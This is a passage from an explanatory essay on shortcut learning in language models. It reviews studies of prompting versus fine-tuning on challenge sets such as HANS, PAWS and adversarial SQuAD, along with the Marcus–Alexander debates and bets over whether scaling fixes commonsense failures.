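Sixteen imbalanced examples produced a gap of 51 points, even though every example had the correct answer and the model's weights never changed. Examples with the opposite imbalance reversed the gap. The Hindsight Neglect task described earlier works the same way, with ten bets whose outcomes happen to match the odds. Fine-tuning data is usually far too large for anyone to check for every accidental pattern. A developer can balance sixteen examples by hand, but this only helps if they know which pattern to look for.

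A well-known result seems to conflict with this. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones and found that this made little difference. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, using two prompting methods and sixteen examples per prompt. Across 26 datasets (only six for GPT-3 and one other large model), random labels usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

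Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text in the ordinary way. The examples apparently help by showing what sort of text to expect, which answers are possible and how to lay them out.

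This partly supports the reply, because a model that barely uses the pairing of texts with labels won't learn many of a dataset's artifacts from that pairing. But its ability to do the task must then come mostly from earlier training, and its shortcuts may too. The two results probably conflict mostly because random labels give the model no consistent pattern to follow, whereas the lopsided WinoBias prompts contained a very consistent one.

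### Prompted models on HANS and PAWS

Si and colleagues also ran the test that the GPT-3 paper lacked. They put sixteen ordinary training examples in the prompt, from either MultiNLI or QQP (the usual training data for the question-matching task), and tested the model on the matching challenge set. What they call GPT-3 was mostly code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model also known as Codex or GPT-3.5. They compared it with fine-tuned models:

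| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large, fine-tuned | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa Large, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |
| code-davinci-002, prompted | 77.6% | 75.3% | 83.5% | 73.7% |

Si and colleagues emphasize how little accuracy the prompted model lost between the ordinary test and the challenge set, which is misleading for HANS. The loss there was small mainly because the prompted model did comparatively badly on MultiNLI, and RoBERTa Large beat it on both tests. MultiNLI also has three possible answers and HANS has two, so the difference between the scores doesn't mean much. PAWS is better evidence for prompting, because the fine-tuned models scored below chance there and the prompted one got almost three-quarters right.

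The average on HANS also hides a large difference between the three versions of the overlap rule:

| Rule: the premise entails... | Prompted model where the rule is right | Prompted model where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made up of its words | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | 84.0% | 53.7% |
| any complete phrase or clause inside it | 87.2% | 42.2% |

The model handled sentences that only reorder the premise's words well. It was still biased towards answering "entailment" when the hypothesis was an intact piece of the premise, though far less than McCoy and colleagues' BERT, which got 4% and 16% of the corresponding items right.

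The sixteen examples are unlikely to have caused this bias. Only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's examples bear on the overlap rule, so only about one in ten random prompts would contain one. Si and colleagues think the bias most likely came from pretraining, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the result on the critics' best-known challenge set is an example of the exception that Brown and colleagues allowed for.

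A further comparison weakens the case that prompting itself avoids artifacts. With four QQP examples in the prompt instead of sixteen, code-davinci-002 scored lower on QQP (78.2%) but higher on PAWS (80.5%), where QQP's usual cue misleads. This is what one would expect if the model were picking up the artifacts from the prompt. However, this is a single comparison, and the choice of examples could explain the difference.

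Si and colleagues also tested text-davinci-001, an older model that they say has 175 billion weights, like GPT-3. Prompted with its weights unchanged, as the newer model was, it scored 72.4% on QQP but only 42.4% on PAWS, hardly better than fine-tuned BERT's PAWS score. A smaller model, text-curie-001, scored only 40.1% on QQP and 32.1% on PAWS. Prompting alone therefore didn't protect a model from the shortcut. Something about the newer model made the difference, but this comparison doesn't show what.

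### When "prompt-based" means fine-tuned

Much of the research on "prompt-based models" from these years tested prompt-based fine-tuning, which changes the weights. For NLI, the model might see the premise, a blank and then the hypothesis, and learn to fill the blank with "yes", "maybe" or "no". A shortcut in such a model is not evidence against a reply that depends on leaving the weights unchanged, although the papers' titles make it easy to confuse prompt-based fine-tuning with prompting alone.

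Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, measured the same model before and after this training. They used RoBERTa Large, first with no examples and then after fine-tuning on up to 512 examples per label:

| RoBERTa Large | MultiNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 51.1% | 62.6% | 49.7% | 64.7% |
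| After 512 examples per label | 84.3% | 54.8% | 88.1% | 50.1% |

The Scramble Test is a challenge set for SNLI, also based on word overlap. On both datasets, fine-tuning made the model much better on the ordinary test and worse on the challenge set. The change was largest on HANS sentences that reorder the premise's words. The fine-tuned model got 100% of them right when the overlap rule gives the right answer and fewer than 10% when it gives the wrong one.

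This supports the GPT-3 paper's zero-shot claim, since the model relied less on the overlap rule before it had seen any labelled data. But at that stage it could barely do NLI, with 51.1% on a three-way test, so it had avoided the shortcut without having much of the skill. Utama and colleagues reduced the damage by penalizing the model for moving its weights away from their pretrained values. They minimized

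α × (error on the examples) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a weight's pretrained value, θᵢ is its current value, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model scored 82.7% on MultiNLI and 60.2% on HANS, so it kept most of its original resistance to the shortcut at a small cost in ordinary accuracy.

In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) found that very little training was enough to make a model rely on word overlap. After they fine-tuned RoBERTa Large on sixteen MultiNLI examples per label, it got 98.7% of HANS examples right where word overlap correctly predicts entailment and 7.4% where it doesn't. With sixteen SNLI examples per label, the figures were 91.3% and 31.7%. By contrast, Mosbach and colleagues found that larger OPT models got better at HANS as the number of fine-tuning examples rose, so the outcome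 depends on the model as well as the method.

Kavumba and colleagues got mixed results on COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event. Some COPA questions can be answered from the wording of the two options alone. With 32 or fewer training examples, the model did about equally well on those and on the others, and with 100 examples a small gap appeared (84.6% and 80.0%). The gap was much larger for a second kind of cue, which links the question to the right option. With 16 examples, the model got 81.6% of the questions with that cue right and 57.9% of those without it. The researchers identified the questions with this second cue by shuffling the words within each option and checking which questions RoBERTa could still answer. The questions RoBERTa failed may simply be harder, so some of the gap might not be due to cues.

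Another of their results is doubtful. They report that RoBERTa reached 90.1% on MultiNLI when given only the hypotheses, and they used this model to divide the test set into questions with and without cues. But Si and colleagues report 89.1% for RoBERTa Large when given both premise and hypothesis, and it is hard to see how removing the premise could raise accuracy.

### Do models follow the instruction?

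The zero-shot claim assumes that an instruction can replace training data by specifying the task. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested whether the instruction's meaning makes any difference. They wrote more than thirty templates for NLI. Some described the task properly ("Can we infer that...?"), and others described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. A third group inserted an irrelevant remark, such as that soup stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

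Most of their few-shot experiments changed the model's weights, including those on ALBERT, T5 and T0. GPT-3 was the exception, because the researchers put its sixteen examples in the prompt. On RTE, the older NLI test, GPT-3 did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant instructions. It scored below chance (50%) only when there was no text besides the two sentences. With no examples, it was barely above chance whatever the instruction, so its few-shot results can't mean that it followed the instructions well.

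T0 allows a cleaner zero-shot test because its developers fine-tuned it on more than sixty datasets phrased as prompts but included no labelled NLI examples. The 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, scored differently with the two kinds of instruction, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still did suspiciously well when the instruction made no sense. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", affected scores much more than the meaning of the instruction did.

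Answering NLI questions correctly when the prompt asks for sports news to be identified is odd, but it isn't a dataset artifact. Sixteen solved examples show what the task is, and a person given them might also ignore a strange instruction. Still, the result removes one reason for trusting prompted models. If the model doesn't get the task from the instruction, it must infer it from the examples, the layout or the possible answers, and accidental patterns can enter through these parts of the prompt.

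### Can a failed prompt count as evidence?

Gwern Branwen attributed many of GPT-3's poor results to testers using the wrong prompt. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he writes that the model's benchmark performance was "sabotaged by bad prompts", among other problems. He stated a general rule in a July 2020 tweet, which a participant quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020): "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling here means having the model generate text. He based the rule on his own experience, having usually found a prompt and settings that worked after GPT-3 first failed him.

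A low score can be the tester's fault. Zhao and colleagues found one prompt with which GPT-3 labelled far too many texts positive. Raising the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 68% probability would have brought its accuracy to 94%. The model could distinguish the texts, but the usual threshold hid this. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of a test on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 never did well. It scored 49.4%, where chance is 50%. Branwen later reported that better prompting could raise this above 70%.

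The first half of the rule is less convincing because it assumes what the critics dispute. They had shown that a model can give right answers without the knowledge those answers seem to require, so a successful sample proves the presence of knowledge only after someone has ruled out a shortcut. Testers also have to rule out luck. Suppose a model guesses at random on 100 two-way questions, and a tester tries fifty prompts and keeps the best. If the guesses are independent from prompt to prompt, the best score will typically be around 61%.

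Without a limit, the second half of the rule has the opposite problem, because no result can count against the model. There are always more prompts to try, so a defender can respond to any failure by saying that some untested wording would have worked. But if a claim about the model's abilities is compatible with every possible result, no result supports it. Scott Alexander relied on the same rule when he reworded prompts that had failed for the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

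In practice Branwen did set limits. He asked critics to try several approaches and examine where the model's answers went wrong, and he was willing to consider that language models lacked an ability once he had ruled out the usual causes of failure. He also treated one failure of his own as informative. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a count is odd or even), the probabilities it gave the two answers stayed almost exactly equal however many examples he added. This is much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a few wrong answers would be.

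A tester can also choose a prompt using one set of questions, test it on another, and report every answer. Ernest Davis, another critic and a computer scientist at New York University, did part of this when he retested a prompt meant to make GPT-3 reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. He added three examples to help the model, allowed it to say "I don't know", and published all the questions he ran with that prompt. GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. Another prompt might have done better, but these results are evidence of how GPT-3 behaves with a reasonable one.

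A model's behavior with an ordinary prompt is often the evidence that matters for shortcuts. The critics asked which rule a model uses, and a model that follows the overlap rule with an ordinary prompt is using a shortcut there, even if another prompt would stop it. Si and colleagues give an example with social stereotypes. After a prompt full of stereotyped answers to questions that had no definite answer, the model got only 2.6% of such questions right. Adding an instruction to treat people equally and not to guess raised its accuracy to 96.6%, so the model could avoid the stereotypes. But the same instruction cut its accuracy on questions that did have a definite answer from 97.3% to 51.5%, because it declined to answer many of them.

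### Is prompting a substitute for fine-tuning?

In 2020, nostalgebraist doubted that few-shot prompting was a good way to build real applications. He pointed out that the GPT-3 paper was about how prompting improves with scale, not whether it was practical. He objected, among other things, that prompting was slow, that a prompt could hold only about 2,000 tokens, and that a prompted model doesn't improve as a product collects more data. He also thought labelled data was easier to get than enthusiasts implied, since an expert can write about a thousand examples in a day or two, which in his experience was enough to fine-tune a model like BERT.

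His objection about shortcuts reverses the usual argument for prompting. He agreed that a fine-tuned model will use easy, stupid rules if they work on its training data. But developers can identify those rules and change the data so that they no longer work, as McCoy and colleagues did when they added HANS-like examples to MultiNLI. Developers don't have this control over a prompted model. They can only rephrase the request to try to make the right answer the most likely continuation, and nobody knew how close that could get them to what they wanted.

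This is a good point about control, but it has limits. The examples McCoy and colleagues added fixed the shortcut they had identified but sometimes created a new one, and the balanced WinoBias prompt shows that developers can also correct some biases through the prompt. nostalgebraist reasoned from his experience of applied work and didn't test for shortcuts. He limited the argument to few-shot use, and said all of his concerns would be irrelevant if OpenAI could afford to store and run fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 for many customers.

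### Prompted models since 2025

Later tests show more clearly how large the GPT-3 paper's exception is. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* found that two cues, fame and word co-occurrence, persisted at every model size. Both are patterns in text generally, so a model can learn them without seeing any labelled comparisons. The order of the two names also had an effect, which resembles the biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. It mostly shrank in larger models, so the hope that scale would help looks better founded for this effect.

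The material people now put in prompts, such as retrieved documents, also contains cues. Irrelevant features of retrieved documents affected even the largest Qwen2.5 model. A developer could at least read the short examples in a 2020 prompt, but nobody can balance the documents in advance when an application fetches new ones for every question.

Post-training has also weakened the reply's central premise, that the model had never trained on the dataset in question. Developers now routinely train models on large collections of instructions, many of them made from old benchmarks. FlanV2, which was used in OLMo-2's later training, includes a task built from SNLI's sentences. Prompting OLMo-2 with an SNLI question doesn't change its weights, but those weights may already reflect the habits of SNLI's crowd workers.

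## What does it show when a newer model fixes an old failure?

In June 2022, Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus argued on their blogs over fifteen short prompts that Marcus had published as examples of language models failing at common sense. Alexander ran the prompts on a newer model, which got most of them right, and concluded that such failures usually disappear within a year or two as models grow. This was the most popular version of the argument that shortcuts are a weakness of small models.

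Nine of the prompts came from an essay on GPT-2 that Marcus wrote in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that a mind can start as a blank slate and learn from experience. He thought that what the model learned was unreliable even with every advantage in data and computing power, so it was time to consider investing in other approaches. The other six came from *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article from that August in which Marcus and Davis reported similar failures in every kind of reasoning they tried. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague ran their prompts.

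Alexander, in *My Bet*, used what he called an advanced version of GPT-3. Here is one prompt from each of Marcus's articles:

| Prompt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts one cookie on each of four plates. The total number of cookies is... | GPT-2: "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | "4" |
| A dining table is wider than the doorway. To get it into the living room, you will have to... | GPT-3: remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw | Remove the table's legs |

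By his count, the newer model correctly answered between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked, and 4.5 of the six that GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a prompt about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and who owns a clean, stylish bathing suit. The newer model's answer still had the lawyer wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

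Alexander argued that if language models do lack some essential kind of intelligence, none of these failures showed what it was, since the next model could fix them. He didn't claim to have proved Marcus wrong.

### Retesting only the failures

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly. It will fail about 50 of them. If a tester reruns the same model on those 50, it will get about 25 right, which looks like an improvement from 0% to 50%. The model would also fail about 25 of the prompts it first got right, but a tester who reruns only the failures won't see that. On six failed prompts, the same model would get at least four right about a third of the time.

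Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the effect is usually smaller, but it applied to at least two of Alexander's six. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 of their tests, most of which ran the same prompt at two settings. At one setting GPT-3 always gave its most probable continuation, and at the other it chose with some randomness. GPT-3 failed the table prompt at the first setting, but at the second it wrote that you would have to take the table apart, and they marked this as a success. On a prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it failed at the second setting and succeeded at the first. So the original GPT-3 could already answer two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as clearly fixed.

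Marcus and Davis noticed the problem within days. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran the whole set, including the old successes, on OpenAI's current version:

| | Tests | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Some of GPT-3's answers got worse between 2020 and 2022. When asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two leave and three join, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, in 2020 but gave five in 2022. Davis and Marcus did find that the newer model was less prone to bizarre answers and strange tangents, and that its errors were subtler.

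The rerun is better designed than Alexander's test, but the small improvement it found is also hard to interpret. With this many tests, a five-point difference could easily be chance. The critics marked the answers themselves, knew which model had written them, and may have been stricter the second time. In 2020 they overlooked GPT-3's habit of repeating itself, while in 2022 a significant fault of style was enough to deny an answer full marks. But the choice of prompts may have favoured the newer model. Marcus and Davis had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped any that it handled well. A different model could do better on the remaining prompts just because it had different weaknesses.

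Marcus and Davis had themselves called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless" and discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress. Their rerun shows that Alexander's six prompts exaggerated the improvement, but it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

### Was it size?

Size was not the only thing that had changed between the models, although Alexander credited it in the full title of his essay ("AI Size Solves Flubs"). In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus identified the current GPT-3 as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That training could fix some of the failures without improving the model's reasoning. In one prompt, the speaker says that the clothes are still at the dry cleaner's and asks, "Where are my clothes?" The original GPT-3 continued in the speaker's voice with "I have a lot of clothes", while the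 newer model answered the question. A model that has learned to answer questions will do this even if it knows no more about dry cleaning than before. The comparisons of model sizes described earlier avoid this problem because the models in each family had similar training.

An earlier retest suggests that instruction training can't explain everything. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* tried Marcus's GPT-2 failures on the original GPT-3 and found that it handled all of them. But the prompt told GPT-3 that it was talking to Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly, and GPT-2 had no such help in Marcus's test.

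Marcus also suggested that OpenAI might have trained the newer model on his published examples. Alexander had tested for this by trying a conceptually similar prompt of his own alongside each of Marcus's, and he reported that the model hadn't simply learned Marcus's examples. This check is the best part of his experiment, but he didn't print the new prompts or their results, so readers can't tell how similar the prompts were to Marcus's or how many the model got right.

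Alexander also reworded two of the failed prompts. The newer model had completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish" and then described a proud Latina from New Jersey. He thought this reasonable, since Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model answered English. A prompt about keys left in a pub took two rewordings. He rightly left the reworded versions out of his score, since rewording just the failures can only raise it.

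### One story with four drinks

Marcus and Davis's set happens to contain a small test for shortcuts. In one prompt, you absent-mindedly pour a teaspoon of something into your cranberry juice. It looks fine, you have a cold and can't smell it, and you are very thirsty. The prompt breaks off at "So you". They ran it with four different additions. The 2020 answers here come from the setting that always gave the most probable continuation:

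| Added to the juice | Original GPT-3 (2020) | Newer GPT-3 (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Bleach | You are in hospital (success) | You taste it and spit it out (success) |
| Suntan lotion | You are in hospital (success) | It has no effect on the juice (failure) |
| Lubricant | You are in hospital (success) | You gag and spit it out (success) |
| Grape juice | You are dead (failure) | It won't taste great but is probably fine (flawed) |

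A single rule, that a story like this ends badly, accounts for all four 2020 answers, including the three that Marcus and Davis marked as successes. The newer model had fewer full successes, but its answers depended much more on what was in the glass, so it looks better on the critics' question of which rule a model uses.

Four prompts run once each are only an anecdote, and the answer about suntan lotion suggests that the newer model's understanding was patchy. Still, the comparison shows what Alexander's method missed. He reran only the grape juice version, and the newer model's ending was to take a sip and see how it tasted. That ending could reflect an understanding that grape juice is harmless, or just a greater tendency to write harmless endings. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the bleach version. Alexander cited none of the critics' shortcut studies, and he ran no test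 that removed or reversed a cue.

### New failures and human errors

Marcus accepted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but replied that the important question was whether the general problems remained. He saw no sign that they had acquired "cognitive models of the world". He thought they were better at matching patterns because they had seen more and longer sequences of words, and that anyone who tried could still easily make them fail.

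He gave a new example from Davis. GPT-3 was asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and was told to think step by step. It wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born and answered that the cow would be alive again in nine months. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) collected more failures from the same weeks. Davis admitted that he had somewhat cherry-picked them, leaving out about ten correct answers on one story, but said they represented the majority of his experiments.

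In a second essay, Alexander answered that Marcus had no evidence of a ceiling. He asked why, if GPT-2 could solve 20% of all possible reasoning problems and GPT-3 could solve 40%, some later model shouldn't solve 100%. He estimated that the human brain has 100 trillion weights, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3, but called this the "irresponsible answer" to a question nobody could answer responsibly. Weak reasoning in a model so much smaller than a brain hardly shows that a larger version would fail.

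When a newer model fixes an old failure, that is a good argument against the claim that GPT-3's failures rule out scaling. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, protested that he had called those failures evidence, never proof. The fix is a weaker argument that scaling will succeed, because results from two models can't show whether improvement will level off. A model can also keep improving on real tests while still relying on shortcuts.

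Alexander's other answer was that people make the same sort of mistakes. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. These percentages fit scores of 11 and 9.5 on the fifteen prompts he had rerun. He also cited interviews by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria. In one, an Uzbek peasant was told that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that a place called Novaya Zemlya always has snow. He wouldn't say what colour the bears there were, because he had never been there. Alexander inferred that logical reasoning isn't built into people either. He thought it develops out of pattern-matching, given enough brainpower and a culture that practises abstract thought, and that a large enough network might develop it too. He was close to 50% confident in this account.

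The comparison with the child is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one silly answer proves that a mind can't model the world. But Alexander reported only the totals for the child and the model, and similar totals can have different causes, so his comparison can't show whether they failed for the same reasons. On HANS, for example, BERT, unlike people, failed almost only where the overlap rule gave the wrong answer. Marcus objected that matching human weaknesses is a poor goal anyway, since nobody would call a machine intelligent for making errors in arithmetic.

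Surge AI, which evaluates language models with human raters, gave five of Marcus's prompts to fifteen people each. Six of the fifteen had the lawyer wear his bathing suit to court, and one of them added, "What's the worst that can happen?" A third of the answers to the language prompts gave something other than the obvious language, including Dothraki, which comes from *Game of Thrones*. The people who wrote these answers presumably knew what lawyers wear and were joking. An odd ending to an open-ended story is therefore weak evidence that a person or model lacks common sense.

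### What could have settled it

Marcus and Alexander both expected newer models to fix many of the published failures, so rerunning the old tests couldn't decide between their positions. Looking for new failures couldn't either. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of errors within a day if they had unrestricted access to GPT-4, but Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed.

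Scaling proponents and Marcus disagreed about how models would do on new questions of the same types. If scale builds general abilities, each larger model should make fewer errors on new questions about moving furniture, for example, including ones unlike anything people usually write about. If larger models mostly match longer stretches of familiar text, as Marcus believed, they should improve on ordinary questions but much less on strange ones.

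To test this, someone could have written several hundred questions of each type, kept them unpublished, and given them to models that differed only in size. Some questions would come in pairs, like the bleach and the grape juice, where a small change reverses the right answer. The tester would count both the answers that got worse and those that got better. Davis and Marcus's rerun counted both, but it used prompts that had been public for nearly two years.

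Marcus's prediction also needed a failure rate. Someone who tries 200 prompts will find about 20 failures in a model that fails one time in ten, and about two in a model that fails one time in a hundred. Both models are breakable, but the second is far more reliable. Marcus allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one, so even a large improvement could have fitted his view. He did promise to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

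### Five forecasts

Alexander ended his second essay with five forecasts, and Marcus answered each one. Three of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The last column gives Marcus's own probability where he stated one:

| Forecast | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model appears that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Agreed |
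| Before 2030, one appears that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning | 66% | Too vague |
| AGI, when it comes, descends in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Too vague |
| It also needs no new paradigm built around symbolic systems that people add deliberately | 66% | 20% |
| It needs no new paradigm of any kind | 40% | 10% |

Symbolic systems store facts and rules explicitly and reason by manipulating them. Marcus had long argued for combining such systems with neural networks, and he objected that a half-symbolic, half-neural hybrid could count as a descendant of GPT-3. He accepted the last two forecasts as bets.

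Alexander and Marcus agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander thought it more likely than not that AGI would need some new paradigm. But the two forecasts that Marcus accepted have no date, and nobody can settle them until people agree that AGI exists and on what counts as a paradigm. The second forecast, which is the most relevant to shortcuts, does have a deadline, the end of 2029. Alexander suggested that beating a ten-year-old on such questions might satisfy it, but he didn't say how many errors would count as "few".

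### The bet on pictures

The exchange had begun with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which often drew everything a description mentioned but combined the parts wrongly. Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix most of this. A reader called Vitor replied that the system lacked a model of the world and that truly fixing the problem would be as hard as building general intelligence. They bet $100 on how well the best image model would do on 1 June 2025.

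The bet used five prompts, including an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. A model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one attempt was right in every detail. Branwen would judge any disagreement.

Some of the prompts worked a little like a challenge set, because a model that combines things in the most plausible way will fail them. Lipstick, for example, is more plausible on an astronaut than on a fox, and DALL-E 2 tended to put it on the astronaut. But allowing ten attempts per prompt made the bet much easier to win. A model that draws a scene correctly only one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one of ten pictures right. With the same odds on all five prompts, it would win the bet about 77% of the time.

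Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, reporting that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and raters at Surge AI accepted only the cat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the robot with the basketball didn't look much like a farmer.

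Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, criticized the method for using five prompts, allowing ten attempts at each and taking the best result from several models. He compared three passes out of five to coin tosses, which isn't quite fair, because a model is very unlikely to draw a llama with a bell on its tail by luck. His better point was that a more careful test, Winoground, already existed. It gives a model two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Knowing which objects appear doesn't help the model match the captions to the pictures. None of the models originally tested did much better than chance, while people scored about 90%. Imagen wasn't among them, and Google hadn't responded to requests to try it.

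Alexander withdrew his claim to have won, and agreed that Marcus had made some useful points about how sure to be after five examples. He still thought that Imagen's pictures were some evidence for progress through scale. He later gave the full history in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025):

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
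| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had said 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen agreeing |

Alexander therefore won clearly, though it took nearly the full three years, and he had first expected most of the problems to be solved within a few months. The result counts against Vitor's prediction that solving the problem would require something close to general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, since the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways.

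### After the bet

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered combining parts into wholes. He argued that five public prompts couldn't show this because a company can train its model on any known problem. Such training is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because when Marcus tested GPT-4o with a similar prompt of his own, it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top.

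GPT-4o did fail on stranger requests. Marcus asked for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. In his first attempt, the person had two arms and the bicycle had a wheel. People in pictures usually have two arms and bicycles usually have wheels, so GPT-4o seems to have drawn the usual forms instead of following the instructions. But Marcus was looking for failures and didn't say how many prompts he tried, so his examples can't show how often GPT-4o fails. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

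Alexander himself had found a picture that GPT-4o couldn't quite draw, of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expected models to succeed once they could plan a picture and check it part by part. He still saw no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. He thought a model that matches patterns as deep as the ones people match understands as people do. He saw a large remaining gap in what he called mental agency, but considered it a difference of degree.

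Marcus has argued that the field is quietly giving up on scale alone, most recently in *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, a World Science Festival conversation with the physicist Brian Greene. His critics reply that he lists failures that newer models have already fixed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post from February 2025, credits much of the improvement to reasoning models, which can check their own work before answering, and describes them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. Their success therefore fits Alexander's forecast that progress would build on GPT-3's kind of deep learning, but it doesn't show that size alone was enough.

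## Was the critics' evidence out of date?

Samuel Bowman made a similar complaint about research papers in "The Dangers of Underclaiming", posted in October 2021, eight months before Alexander reran Marcus's prompts. He thought NLP researchers had become so wary of hype that they often described the best models as weaker than they were, which he called underclaiming. For example, he said, they cited old models' failures as if they applied to new ones. The Association for Computational Linguistics published a revised version of the paper in May 2022.

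Bowman ran no experiments for the paper, but he had helped build the disputed datasets and, unlike Branwen and Alexander, he discussed specific shortcut studies and the models tested in them.

### A distracting sentence

His main example is an experiment from before BERT. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested sixteen models on SQuAD, a dataset of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. A model can often find the answer by looking for a sentence that shares words with the question, so Jia and Liang added to each paragraph a sentence that shared words with the question but didn't answer it.

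When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a leading model correctly answered John Elway. After the researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

A program wrote the first drafts of these sentences. For a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, it replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a fake answer to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the right answer, leaving up to five sentences per question.

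In the harder version of the test, AddSent, the tester tries every sentence on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In AddOneSent, the tester adds one sentence at random. Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit to answers that share some words with the correct one. The sixteen models averaged 75.4 on the original questions and 36.4 on AddSent.

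### How much had newer models improved?

Bowman compared the 2017 model with the best ordinary score, ReasoNet, with two pretrained models that other researchers had tested later. The table adds Jia and Liang's scores for people, and the last two columns give the difference between each adversarial score and the ordinary one:

| | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent | Drop on AddSent | Drop on AddOneSent |
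|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 | 42 | 31 |
| BERT Base (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 | 23 | 15 |
| XLNet Base (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 | 20 | 12 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | 13.1 | 3.4 |

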